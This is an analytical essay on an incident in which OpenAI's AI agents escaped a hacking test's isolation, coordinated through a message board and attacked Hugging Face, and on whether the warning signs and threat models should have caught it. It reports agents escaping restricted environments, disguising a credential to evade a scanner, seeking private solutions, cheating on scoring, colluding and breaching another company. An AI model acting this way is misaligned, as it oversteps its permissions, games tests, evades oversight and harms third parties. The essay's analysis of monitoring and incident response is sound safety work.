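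The long-running model should have helped OpenAI see the danger of persistence. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging system. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them on GitHub, because the rules of the contest it was working on required it. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from a test's servers and disguised a credential to get it past a scanner.

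OpenAI paused that model, built monitoring that looked at whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access several weeks before 20 July. So by the time the attack began, OpenAI had recognised the problem and had at least a partial remedy, but it wasn't using the remedy in its hacking tests.

In June, OpenAI had no rule, set in advance, that it would stop a test if agents got out of it. The lack of such a rule was a bigger problem than the short lead time. Six days would not have been enough to rebuild the research network, but stopping a test is much quicker. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

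### What the warnings supported

In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack seemed to come mainly from an effort to understand how the test was scored. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks because the flaw they had to exploit couldn't be exploited.

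The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. But they believed the scoring system would also check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had got a code by the wrong method. They hoped Hugging Face held clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so the agents could have handed in their codes and passed.

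OpenAI describes the motive slightly differently in its report, saying the agents were looking for solutions online. By either account they were cheating, much as GPT-5.6 Sol had in METR's tests, where it also tried to find out how its answers would be judged.

The June finding therefore supported a prediction that OpenAI's agents would try to cheat in July, but not that hundreds of them would attack another company. To do that, the agents also needed a way out and a way to cooperate. OpenAI had seen both by the end of May, but outsiders hadn't seen either.

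OpenAI could have made a better decision on 6 July without foreseeing the attack. It knew that agents in this test had just seized control of a service that stood between them and the internet, which was enough reason to expect them to try again and perhaps succeed. Going a few more weeks without hacking tests would have done little harm compared with what followed.

Impossible tasks could also have served as an indicator. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents that tried to get out on 8 May and left the first message on 12 May had also been stuck on tasks they couldn't complete. A team could give agents impossible tasks in a well-isolated environment and record how often they give up, ask for help or look for a way out.

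### Whether anyone had described the route

On 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting, according to KQED. The comparison holds for the last part of the route, in which AI agents carry out a break-in, but it doesn't cover where the agents came from.

Other published threat models covered other parts of the route, but none described the whole route. METR had judged in its Frontier Risk Report that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. But OpenAI's staff had started all of the agents in the July attack, so it didn't begin as a rogue deployment. Anthropic's eight sabotage routes include running inside the company without permission and interfering with other AI developers, but none begins with an agent trying to pass a test. The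 nine cyber scenarios by Murray and colleagues all have human attackers.

In its report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, or that attackers are limited by how much individual people can attend to and coordinate. This is good advice for defenders, but the assumption that failed in the test itself was narrower. It was that an agent with no direct internet connection would stay inside. The agents could still reach a shared internet-connected service and, through it, each other.

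Whether an AI system causes harm depends on whether it could, whether it would, and whether its surroundings would allow it. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, and it knew that they cheated. It relied entirely on isolation to prevent harm, and the isolation had already failed in May. A threat model recording that only isolation blocked this route to harm would have shown on 5 July that the case for safety no longer held.

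### How many similar signals led to nothing

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was, once you know it happened. The table above can easily produce this bias, because it lists the signals that resemble the attack and leaves out the thousands of other things OpenAI's staff were looking at.

Cheating is too common to be a good warning sign by itself. OpenAI writes that all current frontier language models do it.

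More serious misbehaviour was also fairly common. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* mentions 44 incidents of misalignment, about 25 of which involved deception. It is a machine-generated summary of METR's report and needs checking against the original. If each incident had led to a two-week pause, developers would have paused for a combined 88 weeks. OpenAI describes the July attack as the first known case of its kind, so presumably none of the 44 incidents had led to anything similar.

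That record should have given little reassurance, though many people would have found it reassuring. A rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened is that their probability could be as high as three divided by the number of trials. So 44 incidents without an attack are compatible with a chance of up to about 7% that any given incident would lead to an attack.

The warnings inside OpenAI were more specific, but they were less clear at the time than they look now. An alert about hacking is less surprising when it comes from a hacking test. After the agents' activity on Hugging Face in May, more than six weeks passed without a known attack there, and OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that activity to the July attack. But the company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

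OpenAI produced some of the most striking evidence only after the attack, by searching its models' written reasoning. In one training run that contributed to the main attacking model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Anyone counting only the total would have seen nothing unusual, so an indicator for this behaviour should record severity as well as number.

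The rise is harder to interpret without a comparison. OpenAI searched with the attack in mind and improved its methods for finding that kind of behaviour. If the same search found a similar rise in models that never attacked anyone, the rise would be a much weaker warning. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder, shortly before that investigation began, METR had called for fuller independent investigations that would examine, among other things, whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

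OpenAI could fairly easily test whether hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. It could mix the alerts from May to July with alerts from quieter months, remove the dates, and ask outside security staff which ones should have stopped a test. If they picked out the alert of 27 June but few of the others, OpenAI responded poorly to a good warning. If they picked out half of the alerts, or missed that one, the response of the people on call is easier to excuse.

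### OpenAI's replay

Business Today reports that in October OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity through its newer monitoring, which in the replay alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than a forecast, because OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the attack and knew what it had to catch. Recorded agents also can't change their behaviour to avoid a new monitor. A replay of one attack doesn't show how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary month.

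Thirty hours before the breach was late on 9 July, but OpenAI's list of events has agents reaching the internet early on 8 July, more than three days before the breach. The replay seems to count the thirty hours from a later escape.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to interrupt the agents. They might not have done so, since on 27 June they received a real alert, understood much of what was happening, and let the test continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing makes its claim more plausible, but the replay tested only the alarm and not how responders would act on it.

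A real escape in September is better evidence, because nobody had built the monitoring system around it. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration mistake. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started to review the alert three minutes later. This is still only one case, and the alarm came after the model had got out.
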